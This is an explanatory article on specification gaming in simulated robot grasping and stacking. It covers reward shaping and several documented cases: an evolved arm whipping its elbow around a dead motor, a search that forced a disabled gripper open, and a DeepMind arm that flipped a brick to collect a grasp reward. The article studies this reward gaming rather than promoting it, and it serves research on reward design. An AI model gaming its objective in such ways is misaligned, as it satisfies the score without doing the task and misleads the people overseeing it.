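# Specification gaming in simulated robotic grasping and stacking: the documented cases

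## How a simulated robot arm is rewarded, and what counts as gaming the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries something, code scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Robotics researchers use it to teach mechanical arms to grasp, move and stack objects. Much of that training takes place in simulation because the methods need so much practice. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, mention hundreds of millions of control steps, which would take a real arm unrealistically long.

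The reward stands in for what the researchers want, and sometimes an arm earns the reward without doing the task. One simulated arm, meant to stack a Lego brick on another, flipped the brick over instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of such behaviour, which is that it satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. Many researchers call this reward hacking. Researchers disagree about whether cases like the brick are ordinary engineering bugs or evidence about more capable systems.

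### The training loop

In *Pick And Place*, a standard task from the Farama Foundation, a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper is meant to carry one block from a table to a target point on the table or in the air above it. The task runs in MuJoCo, a program that computes how bodies move and collide.

Training proceeds in time steps. The simulator's state at each step consists of the positions, angles and velocities of everything in the scene. The policy, the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its next action, receives 25 numbers from that state, including the positions of the gripper and block and the opening of each finger. It also receives the target's coordinates. It outputs an action of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close the fingers. The simulator then advances by 0.04 seconds, and the reward code computes a number from the new state. After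 50 steps, or two seconds of simulated time, the episode ends and the simulator places the block and target at new random positions.

The learning algorithm works to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward that arrives 50 steps from now counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. Since starting positions vary, training aims for a high average return, written J(π) for a policy π. The designer's intention affects training only through the reward, so if a clumsy shove and a neat grasp produce the same return, training does not favour the grasp.

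### Sparse, shaping and staged rewards

A sparse reward depends only on whether a success condition holds. With b for the position of the block and g for the position of the target, the default reward in *Pick And Place* is

r = 0 if ‖b − g‖ < 0.05 m, and r = −1 otherwise.

The arm loses a point on every step that the block is 5 cm or more from the target. This reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random movement almost never lifts a block and carries it to the target. Popov and colleagues started their arm with both bricks on the table and gave it one point only for a finished stack. It made no progress on the full task.

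The usual remedy is a shaping reward, extra reward for partial progress. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, which belongs to an open collection of simulated robot tasks, has a typical one. The arm must put a red cube on a green one, and while it is still reaching for the red cube it earns

r = 2(1 − tanh(5d)),

where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. The formula gives 2 at the cube itself, about 1.08 at a distance of 10 cm and almost nothing at half a metre, so even a random twitch in the right direction produces a slightly better number.

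A staged reward rises as the arm completes subtasks. The lifting task in robosuite, another simulation toolkit, adds up three parts:

r = r_reach + r_grasp + r_lift,

with r_reach anywhere from 0 to 1, r_grasp either 0 or 0.25, and r_lift either 0 or 1. ManiSkill's cube task switches to a higher band at each stage instead of adding, and so does the fullest of the rewards that Popov and colleagues tried. All three pay these amounts on each time step:

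| Stage | Popov and colleagues, stacking | robosuite, lifting | ManiSkill, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the object | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Holding it | 0.25 to 0.5 | up to 1.25 | 4 to 5 |
| Task finished | 1 | up to 2.25 | 6 to 7 while the cube rests in place, 8 once the arm has let go and the cube is still |

Stages suit this kind of work because many tasks divide naturally into them, and it is fairly easy to write a yes-or-no test for each. *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning reward functions, gives the example of opening a cabinet door, where the robot approaches the handle, grasps it and pulls, then lets go and keeps the door steady.

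### What the reward code reads

Those yes-or-no tests need some care, because the simulator tracks only positions, orientations, velocities, joint angles and which surfaces touch. A programmer has to write the rules that infer "grasped" or "stacked" from these data.

Popov and colleagues' reward treated the first brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they said was only possible if the arm was holding it. A programmer can also infer a grasp from contact between the fingers and the block. robosuite has a function for this that returns "true" if any part in one group touches any part in another, but it would also return "true" when a finger only leans on the block.

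ManiSkill counts two cubes as stacked when four conditions hold. Their centres must lie within about 3.3 cm of each other horizontally. The vertical gap between the centres must match the 4 cm edge of a cube to within 5 mm. The red cube must be nearly motionless, and the gripper must not be holding it. Code like this, which checks the simulator's state to determine whether a task is done, is called a success checker.

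Two details of how position is measured matter a lot in the recorded cases. The code usually reads the position of a single point on the block, called the reference point, and a designer can pick the wrong one. The designer also has to choose a frame of reference for the coordinates. *Pick And Place* uses coordinates fixed to the room, in which the block starts at a height of 0.42 m. Coordinates fixed to the table would give the same information only if the table didn't move.

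### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping can change which policy is best. In the classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use this example to introduce a theorem that rules the problem out.

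The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to the next state s′ add the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F then leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ, even a poor one.

The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode of N steps, each potential that one step pays out is charged back at the next, and only the two ends survive:

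F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹F_N₋₁ = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode began, so no policy can influence it. The other term depends on the terminal state and could still favour one policy over another, so the potential of every terminal state must be zero when episodes are finite. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

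Suppose Φ is minus the distance from gripper to block, in metres, and γ is close to 1. Moving the gripper 10 cm closer then adds about 0.1 to the reward, moving it 10 cm away subtracts about 0.1, and moving it in circles adds almost nothing.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from simple rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

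Most manipulation rewards do not have this form. ManiSkill's reaching term gives up to 2 on every step for being at the cube, whereas a potential would reward getting there once. All the staged rewards in the table work this way. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, observe that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on such direct shaping. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, describe the usual practice as hand-made bonuses for subgoals, and point out that a bonus repeated on every step can favour a policy that delays finishing.

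A reward without the guarantee can still be correct. Over a default robosuite episode of 1,000 steps, a gripper that hovers at the cube collects at most 1,000 points before discounting, while one that lifts the cube early and holds it collects close to 2,250. Lifting is still the best policy, but hovering scores nearly half as much and is far easier to find, so training can settle on hovering.

The potential-based form has drawbacks, which helps explain why it is not standard. Jeon and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, though it was much less sensitive to how the designers weighted the terms. They found that the γ inside F made training unstable, so they set it to 1 there, even though this meant the guarantee no longer strictly held.

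The same omission can greatly reduce success in manipulation tasks. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the reward is the plain increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the return is still discounted, the progress terms don't fully cancel. The leftover term rewards the arm for staying in states with high Φ, so it can do well by getting most of the way and stopping. On three tasks with real robots, average success was 85.0 per cent with the policy-invariant form and 41.3 per cent without it, and the arms did stall in "good-enough" states. This is probably compatible with the humanoid result, because the humanoid earned a heavily weighted task reward on every step, which would outweigh a small leftover term, whereas the arms earned only a single point for completion.

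*Beyond Pixels* (2026) proves a version of the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, for multi-stage manipulation. But the guarantee is relative to the reward the designer started with. If a flipped brick satisfies that reward's success condition, flipping remains a best policy after shaping.

### What counts as gaming, and where it comes from

An arm games its reward when it gets a good score but a bad outcome, so dropping the block and scoring badly is just failure. Wang and colleagues used this distinction to build a rough check for their own experiments, most of which were in small grid worlds. The check flags cases where the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent. They call it a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking.

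Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. Let J₁ be the average return under the reward the designer wrote and J₂ the return under the one that captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The paper proves that, if every stochastic policy is allowed, this is impossible only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every reward written for a robot arm fails that standard, so we learn little about a particular task from knowing that its reward is hackable in this sense. The documented cases are informative because training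 actually arrived at the bad policy.

Deciding what counts as gaming still takes some judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum that runs from the flipped brick to move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They concede that there is no objective way to draw a line between the two kinds.

The mistake behind a case of gaming can sit in three places, and each needs a different repair:

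- A reward term can be wrong. It reads the wrong point on an object, leaves out part of the goal, or pays too much for an intermediate step. The repair is to rewrite the term.
- An assumption about the scene can be wrong. The term would be adequate if, say, the table could not move, but in the simulation it can. The designer has to fix the table in place or measure something else.
- The simulated physics can be wrong. In *Robotiq 2F-140 Gripper*, a thread on the chipmaker Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports gripper fingers that sink into the object at high force and fail to hold it at low force. A comment in ManiSkill's stacking code warns that the fast simulator reports a high angular velocity for cubes that are not really rotating. Neither is a case of gaming, but a reward that relies on such readings is open to it.

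The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a simulator bug is itself a false assumption about physics, and that designers usually don't state such assumptions because they never thought of the detail.

For any recorded case, then, there are four things to find out. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle shows how the answers look:

- What did the designers intend? That the bicycle should reach the goal.
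- What did the reward measure? Movement towards the goal, with no charge for movement away from it.
- Which assumption linked the two? That a bicycle which keeps earning reward for approaching the goal must eventually get there.
- What cheap behaviour broke that assumption? Riding in circles, since part of every lap leads towards the goal and the rest costs nothing.

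## Evolved controllers that got around disabled motors and grippers, 1996 to 2015

The two earliest cases with robot arms come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms start with a population of random controllers, the field's usual term for policies, and test each one in the simulator. A fitness function, which serves as the reward, scores each controller. The algorithm then copies the high scorers more often than the low ones, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the cycle.

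*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes two robot arms with disabled parts. A bug had disabled the main motor of one, and nobody had noticed. The experimenters had disabled the gripper of the other on purpose. People from both experiments co-wrote the paper.

### The arm without a main motor

In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in midair. Their lab at the University of Texas at Austin used SANE for its work on robot arms, according to the Neural Networks Research Group's *Robot Control*. SANE is a method that evolves single neurons and assembles them into networks.

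After the two researchers modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm move, they found that the modification had completely disabled the main motor, which turns the arm about its vertical axis. The arm therefore could not turn directly towards a target far from its starting position.

The arm still reached the target. It slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia of the swing turned the entire robot towards the target. It repeated this until it arrived. The slow stroke must have turned the robot back less than the fast one turned it forward, or the arm would have ended each cycle where it began. Presumably the slow stroke was too gentle to move the base.

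The finished controllers reached their targets, so their final scores would not have exposed the bug. The researchers noticed it because training was slow.

This case doesn't fit the usual definition of specification gaming, which requires that the intended outcome is missing. Moriarty and Miikkulainen wanted the arm to reach the target, and it did. The fitness function presumably measured how close it came. Their mistake was to assume that the main motor worked. Whipping the arm wasn't a shortcut either, since turning it directly would have been much easier to learn. The whipping evolved only because the bug had made the direct turn impossible.

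*Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter from a 2025 textbook that Miikkulainen co-wrote, describes the whip as a creative way to compensate for a dead motor. It lists the whip alongside a simulated racing car that took wider and faster lines through curves, and a five-in-a-row program that won by playing a move so far away that the opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed. Lehman and colleagues are more reserved about the whip, saying it was not the solution the researchers were looking for. They classify it as "unintended debugging", their term for cases where evolution exploits or exposes a fault in a simulator or in hardware. They mention no trial on a real arm, so the whip may have depended on how this simulator handled inertia.

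### How MAP-Elites works

The gripper experiment used the algorithm MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the first detailed description of it. MAP-Elites returns the best controller it finds for each kind of outcome, whereas most search algorithms return only the best solution they find or a handful of good ones.

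For a box on a table, it would go like this:

1. The designer decides which outcomes to tell apart and divides them into a grid. If the outcome is the final position of the box, each cell of the grid is a patch of the table.
2. The designer also picks a performance measure, such as low energy use, to rank controllers that produce the same outcome.
3. The program generates a batch of random controllers, runs each in the simulator and files it in the cell where the box ended up. When several land in one cell, it keeps only the best.
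4. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the controller stored there and makes a random change to the copy. It can also mix two stored controllers.
5. It runs the new controller and notes the outcome b′ and the performance p′. If P(b′) is the performance of the controller already in that cell, the new one goes in when the cell is empty or when P(b′) < p′. Otherwise the program throws it away.
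6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until time runs out or enough of the grid is full.

Controllers compete only within a cell, against others that move the box to the same patch. One that nudges the box to the left doesn't compete with one that moves it to the far corner, so a mediocre controller can survive until a better one moves the box to the same patch.

Mouret and Clune write that some cells may stay empty, either because the outcome is physically impossible or because the search missed it. They explain that the program can't aim for an empty cell because nobody knows which outcome a controller will produce until the program runs it.

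Many controllers can lead to the same cell. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) gives the example of a robot arm, where different combinations of joint positions can put the hand at the same point in space. Similarly, a push, a throw and a careful carry could all leave the box on the same patch of table, and a grid of final positions would not record how it got there.

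### Why a search for variety finds rare contacts

A purely random movement has almost no chance of catching an object, according to *open ended learning in robotics* from ISIR, the Paris robotics institute where at least three of the gripper experiment's four researchers worked. A fitness function that counted only completed grasps would therefore have the usual weakness of a sparse reward. Practically every controller in the first batch would score zero, so the program would have no basis for choosing which to copy.

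MAP-Elites can use the failures. Suppose a random controller clips the box and knocks it 5 cm sideways. The box hasn't been grasped, but the result fills an empty cell, so the program keeps the controller and later makes altered copies. Some of these hit the box harder or from another side. A few may drag it to a place where one more small change produces a grasp. Mouret and Clune call it "goal switching" when a controller stored for one cell turns out to be a good starting point for a distant one. They cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than a separate search for each cell did.

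A grasp also has an advantage once it appears, because an arm holding the box can set it down in many places. Small changes to the last part of the movement therefore keep filling new cells. Suppose the grid has 100 cells, pushes have filled 30 of them, and a single grasping controller has filled one more. The program picks that controller as a parent about one time in 31. If its altered copies fill 29 further cells, half of all new controllers will descend from a grasp. The objective does not include grasping, but it rewards reaching many places, and grasping is a good way to do that.

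Researchers still use the algorithm to find varied movements for robot arms. *QDTraj* (2026) applies it to objects with moving parts, starting from hand positions around the object to make useful contact more likely. It then draws half of its parents from the best-performing cells and half at random.

### The gripper that the box forced open

Ecarlat, Cully, Maestre and Doncieux described the original experiment in 2015 in *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*, which Imperial College London lists as a refereed workshop paper. The goal was to build a large collection of controllers that would move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. When the gripper worked, the search produced controllers that moved the box about, grasped it, or launched it into a basket in front of the robot.

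In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for the ordinary setup but give no separate reference for this experiment, so it may be somewhat later. They write that one would naturally expect that the arm could now only push the box around clumsily. Any grid cell that the arm could fill only by carrying the box should then have stayed empty.

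The search found a way to grasp the box with the disabled gripper. Lehman and colleagues show one such movement in a sequence of snapshots. The arm starts with its gripper closed and pushes the box towards its own base. It then draws the gripper closer to the base and sweeps it quickly across the table. The gripper strikes the box at an angle that forces the fingers apart, and the box ends up held firmly between them. The arm can then carry the box to a broad range of positions.

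The researchers had stopped the controller from commanding the gripper, but the finger joints could still move when pushed. The fingers must have given way under a hard enough blow and then kept pressing inwards.

The four questions have less tidy answers here than they had for the bicycle that rode in circles:

- What did the designers intend? They wanted the box moved to many places, and in the follow-up they expected this to happen without a grasp.
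- What did the objective measure? It measured how many different places the box reached. No term in it was wrong, and the box really did reach those places.
- Which assumption linked the two? That an arm which cannot command its gripper to open cannot grasp.
- What behaviour broke that assumption? The fast sweep, which used the box itself to open the fingers.

So the mistake was an assumption about the scene, and counting box positions differently in the objective would not have fixed it. Lehman and colleagues don't record a repair. Someone who wanted only pushes could have made the finger joints rigid in the simulator, or thrown out every trial in which the fingers moved apart. The second option would be safer because it tests directly for the unwanted event, whereas a robot with rigid finger joints could still hold the box another way, for instance by wedging it against the arm.

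Enforcing a rule by removing an ability is generally difficult because the experimenters have to anticipate every physical way the robot could regain that ability. A search can exploit any they miss, and MAP-Elites is well suited to finding them because it keeps any controller that produces a new outcome, however odd the movement.

### Whether the forced grasp was gaming

Lehman and colleagues say that the forced grasp undermined the experimenters' intent and in effect re-enabled the gripper. Their view deserves some weight because Cully, Maestre and Doncieux are among the co-authors and should know what the experiment was for. On this reading, the disabled gripper was part of the specification, although the objective didn't mention it. The arm was supposed to move the box to many places without grasping it, but it moved the box by grasping it.

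On the other reading, the sweep was a good solution to a hard problem. ISIR says it wants robots to explore on their own and learn to pick up, push and throw things, and it stresses that many of the interesting interactions are rare. A robot that discovers how to grasp with a disabled gripper is doing well by that standard. The result was also genuine, since the box moved and the search had no instruction against holding it.

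In related research, working around a broken part is the goal. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), which Cully also co-wrote, uses MAP-Elites to prepare robots for damage. One of its robots is a physical arm with eight joints that move in a plane. The researchers first built a map containing a good controller for every point the gripper could reach, then used it to find a controller that brought the gripper to a target bin. If the forced grasp had turned up in a study like this, the researchers would probably have reported it as a success.

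Lehman and colleagues classify a very similar surprise differently, as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to search for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot does start on its feet, however, and its gait counts as having no foot contact only because the code ignores the first few tenths of a second.

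In both experiments, the algorithm filled cells that the researchers had thought it could not reach. The main difference is that Cully's team wanted every cell of the walking grid filled if possible, whereas the gripper experiment was supposed to prevent grasping. If that is right, the forced grasp counts as a mild form of specification gaming. The arm got around a restriction that the researchers had tried to build into the machine but had never written into the score.

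## The flipped Lego brick of 2017 and the grasp reward behind it

The flipped Lego brick is the best-known case from robotic stacking. It is simpler than the gripper experiment, where no term of the score was wrong, because it came from a mistake in the reward code. The flip happened under one version of a reward that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote for stacking one brick on another.

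Popov and colleagues mention the flip in a single clause of their paper, where they warn that rewards need great care, and they show it in a video. They say the arm got "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". The flip has since become a stock example of specification gaming, but the usual account of it misdescribes the reward.

### The task and how the arm learned it

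The simulation closely matched a Jaco arm in DeepMind's lab. The arm has six joints, and its fingers have three more. Two Duplo bricks, LEGO's large bricks for young children, lay on the table. Each episode started from a random configuration and lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the arm had 7.5 seconds to build the stack. At each step the policy received the angles and speeds of all nine joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and each brick's distance from the pinch point, which is roughly where the fingertips meet when the hand closes. It then output a velocity for each joint.

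The learning algorithm extended Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an existing method that trains two neural networks together, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The policy chooses the arm's actions, and training keeps shifting it towards those the critic currently rates highest. Random noise in the actions makes the arm try things it would not otherwise do. The critic learns only from recorded experience, so its estimates are poor for situations the arm has never been in, such as having stacked one brick on another.

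Most of the paper is about reducing the amount of practice this method needs. Ordinary DDPG updates its networks once per simulated step, and after a million steps it had made no visible progress even at stacking a brick that started in the hand. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies for that subtask appeared after about 200,000 steps. With 16 simulated arms pooling their experience and a suitable reward, the system learned the whole task in under 10 million steps, which 16 real robots could complete in less than ten hours.

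### What each stage paid

The suitable reward took some finding. Popov and colleagues built it from five components:

| Component | When it applies | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The pinch point is inside an imaginary box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is in place on the second | 1 |
| Smooth reaching term | Rises as the pinch point gets closer to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
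| Smooth stacking term | Rises as the grasped brick gets closer to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The arm receives only the rate for the most advanced stage it has reached, so the fullest version of the reward works like this:

- If the bricks form a stack, r = 1.
- If they do not, but the first brick is above 3 cm, r = 0.25 + 0.25(1 − tanh²(w₂d₂)).
- If neither holds, but the pinch point is in the box, r = 0.125.
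- Otherwise, r = 0.125(1 − tanh²(w₁d₁)).

Here d₁ is the distance from the pinch point to the first brick, and d₂ is the distance from the first brick to its place on the second. The constants w₁ and w₂ set how quickly the reward fades with distance. (In the appendix, the last formula has the pinch point where the second brick should be. Read literally, it would pay the arm for keeping its fingers near a brick it was already holding. The paper's own table describes the distance between the bricks, so this is presumably a slip.)

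The researchers compared four versions of the reward. With the stacking reward alone, the arm learned nothing. Adding the grasp reward taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reach reward sped this up considerably, but the arm still never got beyond grasping. Only the version with the smooth terms solved the full task. The researchers therefore needed the intermediate rewards, even though each one was another term that could be wrong.

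### How a flip earned the grasp reward

The grasp test relied on the assumption that only a held brick could be 3 cm above the table. But the code measured the height of a single reference point on the brick, and some points can rise while the brick stays on the table.

A point on the brick's underside sits at table level when the brick is the right way up and rises exactly as far as the brick does if the brick never tilts, so it looks like a natural choice for measuring lift. Turning the brick upside down puts the underside on top, which raises the point without lifting the brick. The simulated scene and its physics were fine. The mistake was to assume that the height of one point shows whether the whole brick has left the table.

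Most people know the case from the 2020 blog post by Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind. According to the post, the arm was "rewarded for the height of the bottom face of the red block". That sounds like a reward that grows with height, and one reader who took it that way asked online why the arm hadn't put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face further.

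Victoria Krakovna, the post's first author, replied that the reward was not proportional to height. The arm received a fixed shaping reward for grasping if the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm. Flipping the brick was an easy way to collect this reward, and stacking it upside down would have been harder for the same amount. Krakovna planned to correct the wording, but the post still had the original sentence in July 2026. *Reward Hacking*, Hasegawa-Johnson's slides for a University of Illinois course in spring 2026, repeats the mistake by giving the reward as the height of the brick's bottom plane.

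Under the corrected account, the reward was a fixed amount above a height threshold, so extra height earned nothing and the easiest way to cross the threshold was as good as any other. If the reward had grown with height, flipping would have been a poor way to earn it, since an arm that raised the brick to 30 cm would have received about ten times as much as one that got it to 3 cm. The correction also shows that the mistake was in a bonus for an intermediate step, which existed alongside a separate reward for the stack, whereas the usual retelling places the mistake in the designers' description of the finished stack.

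An ambiguous sentence in the post most likely means that the reward applied when the arm was "not touching the block", but the published reward does not test for touch. Krakovna's reply does not mention this condition, and Krakovna did not co-write the paper, so the condition may come from an earlier version of the code or be a misunderstanding.

### How high each point on the brick would sit

The dimensions of ordinary Duplo bricks can only illustrate how this could happen, because the paper doesn't state the size of the simulated bricks or which point the faulty code read.

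EduTech Wiki's *Doblo factory*, a guide to printing compatible bricks, puts a brick with two studs each way at about 32 by 32 mm, with a height of 19.2 mm. The studs on top add about 4.5 mm. A brick with two studs by four has the same height and width and is 64 mm long. (LEGO describes Duplo bricks as twice the size of its regular ones, so for those every figure would be roughly halved.) The heights above the table, in millimetres, are then:

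| Point the code reads | Flat | Upside down | On its side | On its end (2×4 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the underside | 0 | 23.7 | 16 | 32 |
| Centre of the body | 9.6 | 14.1 | 16 | 32 |
| Centre of the top face, under the studs | 19.2 | 4.5 | 16 | 32 |
| Whichever edge of the underside is highest | 0 | 23.7 | 32 | 64 |

The upside-down column shows why the choice of point matters. Turning the brick over raises the centre of the underside by nearly 24 mm and lowers the centre of the top face by almost 15 mm. The centre of the body rises by only 4.5 mm, because the brick now stands on its studs.

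But 23.7 mm is less than 3 cm, so a real Duplo brick lying upside down on the table would not have passed the test in Krakovna's account, even with the underside as the reference point. Tilting a 2×2 brick would not have helped either. The farthest points from the centre of its underside are the top corners, 29.7 mm away, so the centre can never be higher than that while a top corner rests on the table.

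Several things could explain the mismatch. The simulated bricks may have been larger than real ones, or the threshold may have been lower at the time. The code may have read a point at the edge of the underside, in which case a brick on its side would pass at 32 mm. The arm may also have left the brick leaning on the other one. DeepMind later released stacking tasks with a simulated Jaco arm and bricks that snap together, which *dm_control* (2020) describes, but assuming that the 2017 bricks were identical would be a guess.

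The table also suggests that moving the reference point to the centre of the brick would not always be enough. It would work for a 2×2 brick on a bare tabletop, where the centre is at most about 25 mm high however the brick rests. But a 2×4 brick standing on its end has its centre at 32 mm and would count as grasped with no hand near it. So would a brick of either size resting loosely on the studs of the second brick, with its centre at about 33 mm.

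A more reliable test would measure the height of the brick's lowest point, which is zero whenever the brick touches the table, whichever way up it is. The test would still need to check that the fingers are touching the brick, to rule out a brick resting on the other one.

### Why learning could stop at the flip

It is tempting to conclude that flipping was the best thing the arm could do under the reward it had. The published numbers suggest otherwise. These are the highest undiscounted returns that different behaviours could earn in 150 steps:

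| Behaviour | Highest return |
|---|---|
| Keeping the hand at the brick | 0.125 × 150 = 18.75 |
| Flipping the brick at once, at the flat grasp rate | 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 |
| Flipping or holding the brick, with the smooth stacking term | just under 0.5 × 150 = 75 |
| Finishing the stack at step 50, counting nothing earned before | 1 × 100 = 100 |

Popov and colleagues do not say which version of the reward was in use when the flip appeared. Under the flat grasp rate, flipping could earn at most 37.5, so even an arm that finished the stack with only 38 steps left would have earned more. The smooth stacking term raises that maximum, but a flipped brick on the table would have to be almost in place on the second brick to earn close to 75. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stacked the bricks robustly. Stacking therefore earned more than flipping under every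 version that rewarded both.

This assumes that the arm could earn the stacking reward when it flipped the brick. The researchers also trained arms on grasping alone, with a reward of 1 per step for a raised brick, and in that task a flip that passed the test would have earned the same reward as a real grasp. But they describe the flip while discussing rewards for the full stacking task, so the assumption is probably right.

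Discounting reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. With γ at 0.99, a brick flipped from the first step earns a discounted return of about 19 at the flat rate, and a stack finished at step 50 earns about 38.

The arm settled for flipping the brick, which earned less than stacking, because the steps from one to the other brought no extra reward. The reach reward draws the hand to the brick, which it is bound to knock about. If a knock turns the brick over, the reward doubles from 0.125 to 0.25 per step, and the critic learns that flipped bricks are valuable. To get from there to a stack, the arm would have to turn the brick back, which halves the reward, then grip it properly and lift it, which only restores the 0.25. Under the flat rate, the reward would not rise above that until the brick was in place on the other one. Small random variations in the movement are very unlikely to produce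 that whole sequence.

A few lucky stacks would not have been enough either. Suppose an arm that tries to stack finishes by step 50 with probability p and earns nothing if it fails. Its expected reward is 100p, which exceeds the flip's 37.5 only if p is above 37.5 per cent. An arm early in training succeeds far less often, so flipping was the better choice at that stage.

Part of the problem was that the arm received the grasp reward on every step. Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based form would have rewarded changes in a state's potential instead. If the potential were 0.25 when the brick counts as grasped and 0 when it does not, and γ were 1, flipping the brick would add 0.25 once and the end of the episode would subtract it, for a total of 0 instead of 37.5. The arm might still have discovered the flip, since the reference point would be just as wrong, but it would have gained nothing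 by stopping there.

### Awkward grips

Popov and colleagues list two other failures in the same sentence as the flip. In one, the reach and grasp rewards led the arm to grasp the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking.

The reward conditions make it fairly clear how this could happen. The reach reward depends on the pinch point's position, and the grasp reward on the brick's height. Neither depends on the brick's angle in the hand or on which parts of it the fingers cover. An arm that lifts the brick tilted, or with a finger across the underside, earns the same 0.25 per step as one that holds it neatly by the sides, although only the neat grip lets the brick fit onto the other brick's studs.

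The smooth stacking term doesn't distinguish the grips either, because it measures only distance. An arm with a bad grip can carry the brick to just above its target and collect nearly 0.5 per step, but it can't go any further. To improve, it has to put the brick down and pick it up differently, losing reward the whole time.

This is a weaker case of gaming than the flip, because the arm did grasp the brick, which is all this stage rewarded. The designers assumed that any grasp would do as preparation for stacking, although they note early in the paper that stacking depends on having picked up the brick in a sensible way. A grasp reward that reflected this would have to include the orientation of the brick and perhaps the position of the fingers, so it would be harder to write and could go wrong in more ways.

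### Holding the brick instead of stacking it

In the remaining failure, the arm did not stack the bricks, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. The published stack condition compares only the positions of the two bricks and does not require the arm to let go, so an arm could press the first brick into place, keep hold of it and still receive 1 per step.

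The gap in reward may therefore have come earlier, while the arm was lowering the brick. With ordinary Duplo dimensions, the underside of a stacked brick is 19.2 mm above the table and its centre is 28.8 mm above. Both are below the 3 cm needed for the grasp reward. If the code uses the height of the underside, the grasp reward stops while the brick still has almost 11 mm to go. If it uses the height of the centre, the reward stops a little over 1 mm before the brick is fully seated. The length of the gap also depends on how precisely the bricks must be positioned to count as stacked, and the paper gives no figure for that.

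A small calculation shows how a short gap can put an arm off stacking. Suppose that 50 steps remain and the arm is holding the brick close to its target, where the full reward pays about 0.5 per step. If it keeps holding, it will earn

50 × 0.5 = 25.

Suppose instead that it tries to stack. It goes unpaid for 10 steps while it sets the brick down. If it succeeds, it then earns 1 on each of the remaining 40 steps, and if it fails it earns nothing more. With a success probability of p, the attempt is worth 40p on average, so stacking pays only if

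40p > 25, or p > 0.625.

An arm that stacks successfully three times out of five should keep holding the brick. While it holds the brick, it gets no practice at stacking, so its success rate does not improve.

Under the published formula, the hand would probably still earn the reach reward of 0.125 during the 10 steps, and again after a failed attempt if it stayed near the brick, which lowers the break-even point to about 54 per cent. Discounting at 0.99 instead raises the original figure to about 66 per cent. The break-even point also depends on how many steps remain. With 100 left, it is about 56 per cent. With 20 left, even certain success would earn only 10, the same as holding, so an arm that has been slow to pick up the brick gains no extra reward by stacking it.

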